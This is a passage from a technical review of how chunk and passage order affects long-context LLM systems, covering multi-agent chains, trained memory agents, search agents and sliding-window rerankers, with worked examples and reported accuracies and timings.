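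Zhang and colleagues also calculated an oracle score by picking the best pass for each question after comparing the results with the correct answer. The average oracle score over the question datasets was 52.2 for two directions, 59.2 for five forward passes and 61.5 for five random orders. They see these scores as evidence of much room for improvement. But chance variation between passes also raises an oracle score, and this effect grows with the number of passes.

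On Qasper, order can't account for the whole gap between the single forward pass and the oracle over five random orders. The oracle scored 15 points higher, but reordering could raise the average by only about 12 points, even if it took every text with more than one chunk from 0 to 100. Some of the gain must therefore come from different outputs for identical prompts. A working system can't use the oracle, which needs the correct answer, and the judge and the vote recovered only a small part of the oracle's advantage.

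### A simple model of overwriting

A chain can lose an early fact whenever a worker rewrites the message. The following model is an illustration and does not come from any of these papers. Suppose that each worker keeps half of the old memory and gives the other half to the new chunk:

new memory = ½ × old memory + ½ × new chunk.

After a forward pass over four items, the last has a weight of 0.5, the third 0.25, the second 0.125 and the first 0.0625. (The remaining 0.0625 is left over from the empty memory at the start.)

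A system can add a backward pass in two ways. With merged passes, both directions start from an empty memory and the system combines the two results, as Chain-of-Agents does. With chained passes, the backward pass starts from the memory that the forward pass produced and keeps rewriting it. The weights are:

| Reading | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
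| Backward | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Merged, equal weight | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.281 |
| Chained | 0.504 | 0.258 | 0.141 | 0.094 |

Merging turns the recency bias into a symmetric U, as in the earlier calculation of position weights. Chaining nearly reverses the bias because each of the four backward steps halves the forward memory, leaving a sixteenth of it. Item 4 gets 0.063 from the backward pass and 0.031 from the forward pass, although it had the largest weight in the forward memory. The largest weight was 8 times the smallest after one pass and is still 5.4 times the smallest after two.

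More generally, if each step keeps a share *a* of the old memory, item *i* of *K* has these weights:

forward = (1 − *a*) *a*^(*K* − *i*)

merged = (1 − *a*) (*a*^(*K* − *i*) + *a*^(*i* − 1)) ÷ 2

chained = (1 − *a*) (*a*^(*i* − 1) + *a*^(2*K* − *i*)).

If each step keeps 90% of the old memory, chaining works well for four items, with the largest weight only 7% above the smallest. But that gap was just 37% after the forward pass alone, so there was less bias to correct. Even at 90% per step, a backward pass over fifty chunks would leave only 0.5% of the forward memory.

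Merging also works less well on long texts, because both passes mostly overwrite the middle. If each step keeps half the memory and the text has twelve chunks, about the NarrativeQA average, the first and last chunks each get a weight of 0.25 in the merged memory, while the two middle chunks get about 0.01 each.

Real workers don't weight chunks by position alone, because a worker that recognises an important fact can copy it unchanged into every later message. Still, overwriting is a measurable problem in sequential readers. Li, Yeh and Li (2026) found in *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents* that one such system kept finding the relevant facts as texts grew longer, but at 896,000 tokens fewer than 30% of the facts it had found were still in the final memory. This loss is much slower than losing half per step, which would leave only 25% after two steps.

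### Which direction keeps the evidence

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoutePrism*, studied order effects in memory systems that store a user's past conversations for an assistant. They fed each system the same records in the original order and in reverse, leaving the dates unchanged. One system grouped similar records and kept only the last to arrive in each group. In their example, a question was about a user's experience of making a budget. The forward pass kept a record about later financial activities and lost the one about the budget, while the backward pass kept the budget record.

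On 63 questions with four to seven records each, reversing the order raised this memory's accuracy by about 44 points, because the useful records tended to come early. Xu and colleagues then checked whether the lost records mattered, using 33 questions for which one order had displaced a single supporting record. Accuracy rose from 21% to 88% when they put that record back, but only to 28% when they instead added an unhelpful record that kept the prompt the same length.

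The forward pass did better on 470 questions with much longer histories of 38 to 62 sessions. With a memory that kept only the last eight sessions it received, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 20.6% of the questions correctly after a forward pass and 8.1% after a backward pass. The difference was largest, at 39 points, for questions about information that had changed over time, since the newer sessions contained the right answer. The better direction therefore depends on where the evidence is, which usually isn't known in advance.

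The same results allow a rough comparison between merging the two directions and keeping a larger memory. The eight-session memory held 21.5% of the evidence sessions after a forward pass and 14.6% after a backward pass. The two sets never overlap in histories this long, so a merged memory of sixteen sessions would hold 36.1%. A single forward pass with room for sixteen sessions held 38.1%. In this case, the extra space explains all the gain from merging.

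### What a second pass can use from the first

In a chain of passes, the second pass can use what the first one recorded, an advantage that the overwriting model leaves out. *Rethinking Document Indexing for LLM-based Analysis* (2026) describes a system that reads every chunk twice to build a record of a document's characters, events and other subjects. In the first pass, the language model reads each chunk in isolation, so it can't connect a passage to a character introduced in a different chunk. In the second, it can use the whole record to make that connection, fill empty fields and recover details that seemed unimportant before. The record grows by adding entries, so the second pass doesn't have to erase what the first one recorded.

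A model can also gain this advantage by rereading forwards. In *MemReread* (Ji, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a model read a text forwards, worked out what was still missing, and read it forwards again with a more specific question. Each rereading used a temporary memory and added only its answer to the main memory, which protected the earlier notes. The model averaged 58.4% on questions that need several facts, compared with 44.6% for a one-pass sequential reader of the same size. The two systems were also trained differently, so rereading may not explain the whole difference.

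### Several paths through the same text

*Tree of Agents* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lets agents choose which chunks of a document to read and try them in different orders. The system normally divides the document into five chunks and gives one to each of five agents, which write down relevant evidence and a first answer. Each agent then reads the others' notes and decides which of their chunks to read in full. If it chooses three chunks, there are six possible orders. The agent updates its notes after each chunk. Finally, each agent gives one answer, and the system takes the majority answer.

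Reading three chunks in all six orders would take 18 updates. The system saves the notes after each step, so the orders 2-3-4 and 2-4-3 can share the update for chunk 2, which reduces the total to 15. It also abandons an order when the next chunk adds nothing useful. If chunk 2 adds nothing useful when read first, the system abandons both orders that begin with it.

Each of the five agents starts from a different chunk and answers from the notes of the longest path it completed, ignoring its other paths. The vote is then among the five agents' answers, not among the orders each agent tried. If every chunk seems useful in every order, all of an agent's paths are equally long and only one of them affects its answer. The extra orders mainly help an agent find a path that it doesn't abandon early.

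Yu and colleagues tested the system on 100 multiple-choice questions about detective stories (DetectiveQA) and 100 about novels (NovelQA), with three runs of each. The table below gives the accuracies. In the simple vote, agents read separate chunks and answer without exchanging notes.

| Method | DetectiveQA, Llama-3.1-8B | NovelQA, Llama-3.1-8B | DetectiveQA, DeepSeek-V3 | NovelQA, DeepSeek-V3 |
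|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Agents | 25.3% | 26.3% | 31.0% | 48.0% |
| Simple vote | 33.0% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 41.3% |
| Tree of Agents | 54.3% | 45.0% | 57.3% | 47.3% |

Tree of Agents beat Chain-of-Agents by a wide margin in three of the four comparisons and was slightly behind in the fourth. But the chain used chunks of only 4,000 tokens, so its agents rewrote the message many more times. With chunks of 16,000 tokens, Chain-of-Agents reached 45.0% on DetectiveQA and 41.0% on NovelQA with the Llama model. Rewriting the message less often thus cut the gap to Tree of Agents by more than two thirds, from 29.0 to 9.3 points on DetectiveQA and from 18.7 to 4.0 points on NovelQA.

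The Llama model's accuracy on NovelQA also depended on the number of agents. It was 45.0% with five agents, but 25.0% with three and 28.0% with seven. Yu and colleagues did not test a version in which each agent tried only one order, so it is unclear how much the additional orders contributed. Most of the improvement could come from letting agents read each other's notes and choose chunks.

For 100 NovelQA questions with DeepSeek-V3, Tree of Agents made 2,534 model calls and Chain-of-Agents made 2,287. Without saving notes or abandoning paths, the tree would have needed about 3,600. Tree of Agents processed 25% more tokens than the chain in that test, but more than twice as many in the other three combinations of model and dataset. The savings depended on how often the model labelled a chunk useless. With Llama, they were only about 5% of the token count.

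A system can also shorten the chain without reading anything twice. In *Graph of Agents*, Joo, Ishida and colleagues (2025) divided the chunks into groups with similar content and ran a separate chain on each group. After each step, the system chose the next chunk by its relevance to the question, given the summary so far. A manager then combined the final summaries. This method raised the average score on six question datasets by 16.35% relative to a single fixed chain.

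In the overwriting model, splitting twelve chunks into three chains of four reduces the maximum number of later updates that can dilute a chunk from eleven to three. The chains can run at the same time, and the number of worker calls stays the same. But a worker can't use a fact from another chain, so the grouping has to keep related chunks together.

### Choosing one order in advance

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Chow-Liu Ordering for Long-Context Reasoning in Chain-of-Agents*, kept a single chain but reordered the chunks so that related ones were closer together. The method is named after Chow and Liu, who showed in 1968 how to approximate the relationships among many variables with a tree. The best tree has the largest total mutual information across its links, where mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

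Mutual information between chunks of text is hard to estimate, so Gupta and colleagues used the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). The method compares every pair of chunks and builds the tree with the greatest total similarity. It starts from the chunk most similar to the question, then reads that chunk's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. Suppose the tree links chunk 3 to chunks 1 and 4, and chunk 1 to chunk 2. If chunk 3 best matches the question, the chain could read them in the order 3, 1, 4, 2.

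They compared this order with the document's own order and with a ranking of chunks by similarity to the question. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about long books was as follows:

| Model | Document order | Most similar first | Chow–Liu order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.89% | 26.20% | 30.26% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.22% | 67.39% | 70.29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.84% | 84.33% | 85.07% |

Chow–Liu order scored 5.4, 5.1 and 2.2 points higher than document order. On two sets of open-ended questions, where a language model scored the relevance of the answers, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 5.5 points. The chain still makes one worker call per chunk. The extra work is computing and comparing the embeddings, which takes 496 comparisons for a text of 256,000 tokens in 8,000-token chunks. This requires far less compute than a second pass by the language model.

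The size of the gain is uncertain. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice test with two other similarity measures, GPT-4.1 mini scored 72.83% and 73.26% in document order, compared with 65.22% in the main test. Document order doesn't use the similarity measure, so these scores should have been about the same, but the difference from the main test is larger than the gain from reordering. Chow–Liu order beat document order for all three models under all three measures, which makes a small real advantage likely, although the nine comparisons are not independent. But with a measure based on shared words, Chow–Liu order scored 1.1 points below the simple ranking for GPT-4.1 mini.

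Gupta and colleagues did not test a reversed or random order, so their results don't show whether the most relevant chunk should come first. Later workers can use an early relevant chunk to decide what to look for, but its content is then rewritten the most times and may be lost. Reading the same tree order backwards would put that chunk last, where no later worker could overwrite it, without extra worker calls.

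## Memory agents that read a long document once

Chain-of-Agents relies on written instructions to make each worker keep the important facts. MemAgent, a system from Hongli Yu and colleagues, reads in almost the same way, but its developers trained the model for this task. The model reads a document in chunks of about 5,000 tokens and, after each chunk, replaces its notes with a new version of limited length. It answers from the final notes, as the manager in Chain-of-Agents does.

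MemAgent is trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that end in a correct answer and adjusts the model's weights to make similar attempts more likely. Training helps most with long documents. *PARSER* compares MemAgent with and without training, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and training documents of about 28,000 tokens. On HotpotQA questions, training raised accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3% for documents of 7,000 tokens, and from 19.8% to 72.9% for documents of 896,000 tokens.

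Much of what the model learns is probably how to carry a fact through many rewrites. In *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents*, Li and colleagues measured the loss of facts in an untrained model. They also reduced this loss without training by dividing the notes into four blocks and letting the model rewrite only the block that had gone longest without a change, so each fact went through about a quarter as many rewrites. With documents of 896,000 tokens and the same total space for notes, this raised the share of surviving facts from under 30% to 74% and accuracy from 21.6% to 49.7%.

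### Position, order and distance

Three tests in *PARSER*, each with 512 questions, varied where the evidence appeared in very long documents. They compared the trained MemAgent with ReMemR1, which can look up its own earlier notes, and with PARSER, in which a separate reader handles each chunk.

In the first test, all the evidence for a question lay within one tenth of an 894,000-token document, and the researchers moved it step by step from the first tenth to the last. MemAgent's accuracy dropped markedly when the evidence lay between the 50th and 70th percentiles. The paper attributes this to how full the notes are when the model reaches the evidence and how many rewrites remain. Near the start, the notes are almost empty, so the model can collect the evidence and work out the answer before they fill up. Evidence near the end goes through few rewrites. Just past the middle, the notes are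 already full of other material, and a new fact must survive about 70 more rewrites. ReMemR1 was less sensitive to position, and PARSER's accuracy was stable.

Under a simple overwriting model, the earliest evidence would give the worst results because it goes through the most rewrites. MemAgent probably avoids this because a finished answer is short and easy to copy from one version of the notes to the next.

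The second test used questions that compare two films through their directors. One version of each document gave the facts in logical order, with each film's director before that director's date of death, and the other reversed that order. Reversing the order sharply lowered the accuracy of MemAgent and ReMemR1, while PARSER's stayed about the same.

One of these questions was which film's director died earlier, *Everything's Ducky* or *Karthika*. In the reversed document of 6,400 paragraphs, M. Krishnan Nair's death in 2001 came in paragraph 483 and Don Taylor's death in 1998 came in paragraph 3,911. The paragraphs linking the two men to the films came later, at 5,527 and 5,631. When MemAgent reached the dates, nothing in its notes marked them as relevant, and it left both out. However, it saved the dates of unrelated directors, such as Wallace Fox and Louis Malle, so its choices were partly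 arbitrary. The final notes contained both directors' names but neither date of death, so the model could not compare them.

A backward reading pass does the same to any document that presents its facts in logical order, so the test supports the earlier explanation for the weak backward pass in Chain-of-Agents.

The third test kept two pieces of evidence in their logical order, with 1,600 paragraphs before the first and 1,600 after the second, and varied only the number of irrelevant paragraphs between them. As that number grew, MemAgent and ReMemR1 became less accurate, because they had to retain the first fact through more memory rewrites before reading the second. PARSER's accuracy was again stable.

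### Three ways to look again

ReMemR1, which Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Look Back to Reason Forward*, saves every version of its notes. After each chunk, the model writes new notes and a short search query. Software finds the saved version that contains the largest share of the query's words, and the model receives it along with the next chunk. With 7-billion-parameter models and 6,400 passages per question, ReMemR1 reached 80.8% accuracy on HotpotQA and 50.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 75.8% and 44.7% for MemAgent.

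ReMemR1 can search its old notes to recover a fact it wrote down and later dropped, but not one it never wrote down. If it left out the directors' dates, as MemAgent did, the search would not help, which would explain why it also failed the order test.

A poor query can even make the answer worse. Ji and colleagues describe a counting task in which ReMemR1 kept searching its notes for "who's the president of the United States?", received irrelevant fragments and counted one event instead of ten. MemAgent, which has no search step, counted all ten. Ji and colleagues designed this task to expose such failures, so it doesn't show how common they are.

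Their own system, MemReread, rereads the document itself with a narrower question. In the film example, the notes after the first pass contain the name Don Taylor, so the next question could be when he died. The date in paragraph 3,911 would then be easy to recognise.

The earlier comparison between MemReread and MemAgent did not show how much of the gain came from differences in training, but Ji and colleagues' tests of reduced versions of their system help to answer this. With one reading, average accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 47.1%. Reading four consecutive copies of the document with the original question raised it to 54.4%. The full system, with up to four readings and new questions, reached 58.4%. Repetition alone accounts for about 7 of the 11 points gained, and the new questions for the other 4. In a sample of the remaining errors, about 90% began when the model misinterpreted a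 passage, which a further reading may not correct.

Instead of keeping running notes, PARSER splits the document into chunks of up to 4,096 tokens and gives each one to a separate reader, a 4-billion-parameter model. A lead agent, which never receives the document, sends the same question to all the readers at once. Each reader returns a quotation and a short answer, or "Unknown". The lead agent uses the findings to write its next questions, for up to twelve rounds. Only the lead agent has special training.

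The lead agent first requested the directors of the two films. One reader returned Don Taylor and another returned M. Krishnan Nair. In the next round, the lead agent requested their dates of death, and two other readers supplied them. The position of the dates in the document made no difference because every reader received the new questions.

The following accuracies, in percent, come from systems built on the same 4-billion-parameter model and trained on the same questions. The averages cover eight document lengths, from 7,000 to 896,000 tokens.

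| Method | HotpotQA, average | HotpotQA, 896,000 tokens | 2WikiMultiHopQA, average | 2WikiMultiHopQA, 896,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent | 78.6 | 72.9 | 60.6 | 45.1 |
| ReMemR1 | 78.9 | 73.4 | 77.4 | 60.7 |
| PARSER | 84.6 | 85.4 | 87.0 | 87.0 |

PARSER's advantage is mainly on long documents. At 7,000 tokens, ReMemR1 scored slightly higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA (88.5% against 87.0%). Each length was tested with only 128 questions, so gaps of a point or two mean little, but the gaps at 896,000 tokens are much too large to be noise. The design seems to matter more than the training, since an untrained PARSER scored 72.9% on the longest HotpotQA documents, the same as the trained MemAgent.

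Separate readers also have a weakness, because each receives only the question and its own chunk. When the lead agent requested the name of Princess Elene of Georgia's husband, a reader whose chunk was about Elena Vladimirovna of Russia returned Prince Nicholas of Greece and Denmark. The lead agent accepted this answer, although another reader had returned evidence for the correct husband. PARSER is also not strictly permutation invariant, because the text within each chunk still has an order and the lead agent receives the findings as a list.

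### What looking again costs in time

Like Chain-of-Agents, MemAgent has to process its chunks one after another. For an 896,000-token document, it writes about 187,000 tokens of notes in total. PARSER's lead agent and readers together write about 1,300, since most readers only return "Unknown". The times below, in seconds per question, are the total time for 128 questions divided by 128.

| Requests processed at once | MemAgent | PARSER | MemAgent's time as a multiple of PARSER's |
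|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 876 | 78 | 11.2 |
| 16 | 102 | 59 | 1.7 |
| 32 | 75 | 59 | 1.3 |

MemAgent uses little of the GPU's capacity when handling a single request. With sixteen requests at once, the GPU can work on other documents while each chain waits for its next step, so the time per question falls by almost 90%. PARSER gains much less because its readers already run in parallel. It also processes each chunk repeatedly, typically in about four rounds. The question comes after the chunk in each reader's prompt, so the software can reuse the KV cache from the first round. But when many long documents share memory, it has to discard the cache and process the chunks again.

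MemAgent ran on one H100 processor, while PARSER used an H100 for the readers and a smaller RTX 3090 for the lead agent. The paper's justification for comparing them on different hardware is that PARSER's two processors take turns. Someone who pays for both might still count both, in which case PARSER takes about 118 processor-seconds per question with sixteen requests, slightly more than MemAgent's 102, although one of PARSER's processors is cheaper. PARSER clearly shortens the wait for a single user, but it doesn't clearly reduce the total equipment needed.

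Ji and colleagues timed the other methods on identical hardware, using four A800 processors and documents of a million tokens:

| Method | Average accuracy, 8,000 to 1 million tokens | Seconds per question at 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MemAgent | 44.6% | 44 |
| ReMemR1 | 46.3% | 52 |
| MemReread | 58.4% | 158 |
| MemReread-Flash | 53.1% | 59 |

MemReread-Flash reads the whole document once, then uses a keyword search to choose an eighth of the chunks for each rereading. It keeps more than half of the accuracy gain and takes about a third more time than MemAgent. ReMemR1 took 18% longer than MemAgent, although Shi and colleagues put the overhead of searching old notes at under 0.2%. The search is quick, but the model also has to write the queries and process the retrieved notes.

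These times are not comparable with those in *PARSER*, where MemAgent took up to 876 seconds. The two papers used different models, and no experiment here compares MemReread with PARSER directly.

### What a backward pass would add

None of these papers tested a full backward reading pass, but the three tests suggest that adding one could help a serial reader like MemAgent find evidence in positions where it is weak. Evidence at the 60th percentile moves to the 40th when the model reads backwards, which is outside MemAgent's weakest range. Evidence at the 40th percentile moves into that range, so the system would need both passes and a way to tell which one had found the evidence. A backward pass would not help with the distance between two facts, which is the same in both directions.

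The effect on logical order depends on how the system combines the passes. Suppose that a question needs a chain of facts and that the model can recognise each fact only once it has noted the one before. Suppose also that it never loses a fact from its notes and that the facts are equally likely to appear in any order. Counting the possible orders, which none of the papers does, gives the share in which the model finds the whole chain:

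| Reading | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | 50% | 17% | 4% |
| Forward and backward with separate notes, merged at the end | 100% | 33% | 8% |
| Forward, then backward with the same notes | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| Forward twice with the same notes | 100% | 83% | 50% |

With two facts, a second pass is enough if it changes direction or keeps the notes. With longer chains, keeping the notes helps more than changing direction, and a second forward pass works better than a backward one. Suppose the document gives the facts in the order 2, 1, 3. The first forward pass finds only fact 1. A second forward pass then finds fact 2 at the start and fact 3 at the end. A backward pass reaches fact 3 before it has fact 2, so it misses fact 3. For three facts, the backward pass does better only when the document gives them in the order 3, 2, 1.

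These shares are too optimistic because real notes lose facts. Real documents also don't arrange their facts at random. An author who introduces people before discussing them makes the forward order more likely, which further weakens the case for reading backwards. The MemReread results are consistent with this, since plain forward repetition already gave a large gain.

A second pass of either kind roughly doubles the time a serial chain takes. At 876 seconds per pass, two passes over one long document would take about 29 minutes when the system processes a single request. Forward and backward passes with separate notes could run at the same time on two processors, but they are the less effective combination in the table.

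### The order of compression and the order of presentation

A memory agent first decides what to keep and then answers from what it kept, and order could affect either stage. Wan, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *MORSE*, separated the two in a related kind of system, a compressor that deletes the less useful sentences from retrieved passages before a language model reads them. It gives each sentence *u* the score

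log *p*(*u* | *q*, *h*) − log *p*(*u* | *h*),

where *h* is all the text before the sentence. The score measures how much the question *q* raises the probability of the sentence, beyond what the earlier text already does. A sentence that repeats earlier information scores low, which prevents the compressor from spending space on duplicates.

The compressor credits information to the first passage that mentions it, even if a later passage is more useful. In one example, a passage that lacked the answer came before an overlapping one that contained it. The sentence with the answer scored 0.45 and ranked 32nd, and the compressor deleted it. With the two passages swapped, the same sentence scored 9.04 and ranked second, and the compressor kept it even when cutting the text to a sixteenth. In the same test on 399 pairs of passages, with a quarter of the text kept, putting the stronger passage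 first saved 170 supporting sentences and lost 16.

Wan and colleagues then varied the order for compression and the order in the final prompt independently. Each was either the original order or an order by relevance, with the most relevant passage first. (They call the second one "reverse" because it measures how probable a passage makes the question, instead of the other way round. It doesn't involve reading backwards.) The table shows the average change in answer score, on a scale of 100, over twelve combinations of dataset, number of passages and degree of compression:

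| Order during compression | Original order in the final prompt | Relevance order in the final prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | +0.05 |
| By relevance | +5.38 | +4.03 |

Nearly all the benefit of ordering by relevance came from the compression stage, where it also raised the survival rate of supporting sentences by 9.6 points. The order of the final prompt made almost no difference, probably because little text was left by then. MemAgent's failures also arise while the model is choosing what to keep.

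That doesn't mean a memory agent should always read the best evidence first, because the main version of this compressor scores every sentence before deleting any and so doesn't repeatedly rewrite early sentences. In MemAgent, early evidence can guide the rest of the reading, but the model has to copy it correctly many more times than later evidence.

The compressor can also benefit from trying several orders. MORSE compresses the passages in order of relevance and in four random orders, then keeps the compressed version that makes the question most probable. On 100 HotpotQA questions, with a quarter of the text kept, this raised the share of supporting sentences that survived from 67.3% to 71.8%. The time per question rose from 0.21 to 1.89 seconds, even with five graphics processors in parallel. Unlike the oracle in Chain-of-Agents, MORSE doesn't need the correct answer to choose between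 orders.

### Agents that search step by step

A search agent has even more control over what it reads, because it writes its own queries and chooses which results to open. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether the first result sways the answer. They generated small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so models could not answer from memory. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. The two versions of the page differed only in whether the document supporting the right answer came before or after the one supporting the wrong answer. An agent could make three tool calls, for example to search once and open two documents.

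In a second condition, the models had no search tool and received all five relevant documents in full, again with either a right or a wrong one first. The table shows, for six of the ten models, how many percentage points more often the model gave the wrong answer when the document supporting it came first:

| Model | When searching | With all the evidence supplied | Searches that ended without a choice |
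|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

Nine of the ten models had a clear order effect when searching, but only Qwen3-Next had one when the models were given all the evidence. GLM-5's effect is small partly because it rarely commits to an answer, which limits how often it can commit to a wrong one.

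Some agents answered wrongly because they stopped before opening the right document. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 left the right one unopened in 142 of 200 trials and gave the wrong answer in 43% of those. In the other 58 trials, it opened the right document and never gave the wrong answer. MiniMax M2.5 nearly always opened the right document but still gave the wrong answer in 66% of the trials in which it did. Making an agent open more documents would therefore help Claude Opus 5 more than MiniMax M2.5.

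The two conditions differ in more than the search step, as Xiao and Yu acknowledge. In their printed example, three of the five relevant documents support the right answer and two support the wrong one. A model that receives all five can follow the majority. An agent that uses its three calls on the first page and its two conflicting documents has no majority to follow, and declining to choose may be the best response. This difference in difficulty probably explains part of the contrast. A fairer test would give both groups the same documents.

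In another experiment, they filled an agent's history with ten fruitless search steps and measured how often it then switched to the productive line of search. Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of trials after a neutral history of the same length, but in only 23.5% after the fruitless one. Seven of the other eight models tested had smaller drops, of 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and MiniMax M2.5 had none. A second reading pass that starts from the first pass's notes could continue following a wrong lead in the same way. Starting with empty notes would avoid that risk, but the second pass would lack the names and links that help it recognise new evidence.

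## Ranking 100 passages with a sliding window

Search systems often use a language model to reorder their results. A fast method such as keyword search first picks perhaps 100 passages, and the model then sorts them by relevance to the question. In listwise reranking, the model receives a numbered list of passages in one prompt and writes the numbers from most to least relevant, for example [2] > [3] > [1]. If the list doesn't fit into one prompt, the model can read it in steps, carrying passages from one step to the next where a memory agent would carry notes.

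*Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023), by Sun, Yan and colleagues, introduced the usual procedure, now known as RankGPT. The model first sorts the last 20 passages. The window then moves ten places towards the front, and the model sorts the 20 passages there, until it reaches the top of the list. On DL19, a standard set of 43 search queries, this raised the score of a keyword search from 50.6 to 65.8 with GPT-3.5 and to 75.6 with GPT-4. (All ranking scores in this section are NDCG@10, the measure used earlier for pairwise ranking.)

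### Nine calls from back to front

With 100 passages, a window of 20 and a step of 10, one pass takes (100 − 20) ÷ 10 + 1 = 9 model calls. The table shows the position of a highly relevant passage that the search system ranked 95th, assuming the model sorts every window perfectly and no other passage is more relevant.

| Call | Back-to-front window | Rank after the call | Front-to-back window | Rank after the call |
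|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81–100 | 81 | 1–20 | 95 |
| 2 | 71–90 | 71 | 11–30 | 95 |
| 3 | 61–80 | 61 | 21–40 | 95 |
| 4 | 51–70 | 51 | 31–50 | 95 |
| 5 | 41–60 | 41 | 41–60 | 95 |
| 6 | 31–50 | 31 | 51–70 | 95 |
| 7 | 21–40 | 21 | 61–80 | 95 |
| 8 | 11–30 | 11 | 71–90 | 95 |
| 9 | 1–20 | 1 | 81–100 | 81 |

In a back-to-front pass, the first call lifts the passage to rank 81, which puts it inside the second window, and later calls keep lifting it until it reaches the top. In a front-to-back pass, the model doesn't read the passage until the last call, which can lift it no higher than rank 81. However, a front-to-back pass is good at moving irrelevant passages down, and can take one from rank 5 to rank 100.

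A back-to-front pass carries at most ten passages forward from each window, because the lower ten fall outside the next one. That is enough to find the ten best passages wherever they start, since each has at most nine better passages in its window. The eleventh-best passage may not reach its correct rank. If the eleven best passages all start between ranks 81 and 100, the first call puts the eleventh at rank 91, and no later call in that pass includes it.

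The calls can't run in parallel, because each window contains passages from the one before. The model also reads most passages twice, for a total of 180 passage readings.

### What a second pass adds

Suppose that the twenty best passages all start between ranks 81 and 100, again with perfect sorting:

| Passes | Calls | Final ranks of the ten best | Final ranks of the next ten |
|---|---|---|---|
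| Back to front | 9 | 1–10 | 91–100 |
| Back to front, twice | 17 | 1–10 | 11–20 |
| Back to front, then front to back | 17 | 1–10 | 81–90 |

The second pass takes only eight calls because it can skip the ten passages already in place. A second pass in the same direction brings the next ten passages to the top, while one in the opposite direction moves them up by only ten places. Running the front-to-back pass first gives the same final ranks as running it second. A front-to-back pass does fix the ranks of the ten least relevant passages, but few applications need those. Sorting the whole list with repeated back-to-front passes takes 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 calls.

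A second pass might correct some of a real model's mistakes, but none of the studies discussed here measured how much a second pass with the same model adds. The closest result comes from Sun and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rerank the top 30 passages from GPT-3.5's ranking. With the same window and step, that takes two GPT-4 calls instead of nine. The average score over eight datasets rose from 49.4 to 53.7, at about a fifth of the cost of using GPT-4 throughout. GPT-4 was much stronger than GPT-3.5, so the gain may have little to do with repetition.

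### Passages trapped near their starting rank

*Rank-without-GPT* (Zhang, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2023) plots the ranks of relevant passages before and after reranking, once with a model that scores each passage separately and once with a sliding window. With the sliding window, many relevant passages rose within their own window or the next one and then stopped. This happened at every level of relevance, although the paper shows it only as a heatmap and gives no count. Other passages climbed much further, and the sliding window filled the top 20 from a wider range of starting ranks than the model that scored passages separately.

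Some trapping is unavoidable when a query has more than ten relevant passages, because each window can move only ten passages up. The rest comes from sorting mistakes, which accumulate as a passage moves up through the windows. To reach the top ten from rank 95, a passage has to finish in the upper half of nine windows in a row. If the model puts it there 95% of the time, independently in each window, its chance of reaching the top ten is 0.95⁹, or 63%. A passage that starts at rank 5 is in only one window, so its chance of finishing in the top ten is 95%.

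Models also sometimes leave passages out of the ranking they write. The software then usually adds the missing passages at the end in their original order, as Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*. This can leave a relevant passage in the lower half of a sliding window, which the next window doesn't cover.

### Shuffled and reversed lists

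If the model sorted perfectly, one back-to-front pass would put the same ten passages on top from any starting order, so any effect of the starting order on the top ten comes from the model's mistakes. In *ListT5*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2024) shuffled the top 100 results of a keyword search before reranking them. Across five datasets, GPT-3.5's average score fell from 58.1 to 49.3. RankVicuna, an open model whose training included shuffled lists, fell only from 59.1 to 57.4. Reversing the list is harsher than shuffling it, and it halved GPT-3.5's score in the comparison with pairwise ranking.

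Order still matters when a model reads all the passages at once. *ResRank* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compresses each passage into a single vector so that a second model can read 100 of them in one run, without windows. It then scores each passage by how similar its vector is to one that summarises the whole input. On eight datasets from BEIR, a widely used collection of search tests, its average score was 54.4 with the passages in the keyword search's order, 51.6 in random order and 48.2 in reverse order.

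Ke and colleagues attribute the 6.2-point loss to causal attention, but their scores suggest that reversal also removes useful information. The largest losses were on Touche (13.0 points) and Signal (12.1 points), the two datasets where reranking helped least. On Touche, reranking lowered the score from 44.2 for the plain keyword ranking to 39.5. A model biased towards early passages partly preserves the search system's ranking, which helps when that ranking is good, but the same bias works against that ranking when the list is reversed.

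Attention-based rerankers showed smaller and more mixed changes. They write no ranking, and instead measure how much attention the query's tokens give to each passage. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, compared three versions on the top 40 passages, using Llama-3.1-8B and 15 BEIR datasets:

| Attention heads used | Original order | Reversed | Random |
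|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 50.2 | 48.1 | 48.1 |
| Heads that attend most to relevant passages | 51.3 | 49.2 | 49.9 |
| Heads that best separate relevant from irrelevant passages | 52.1 | 51.5 | 51.1 |

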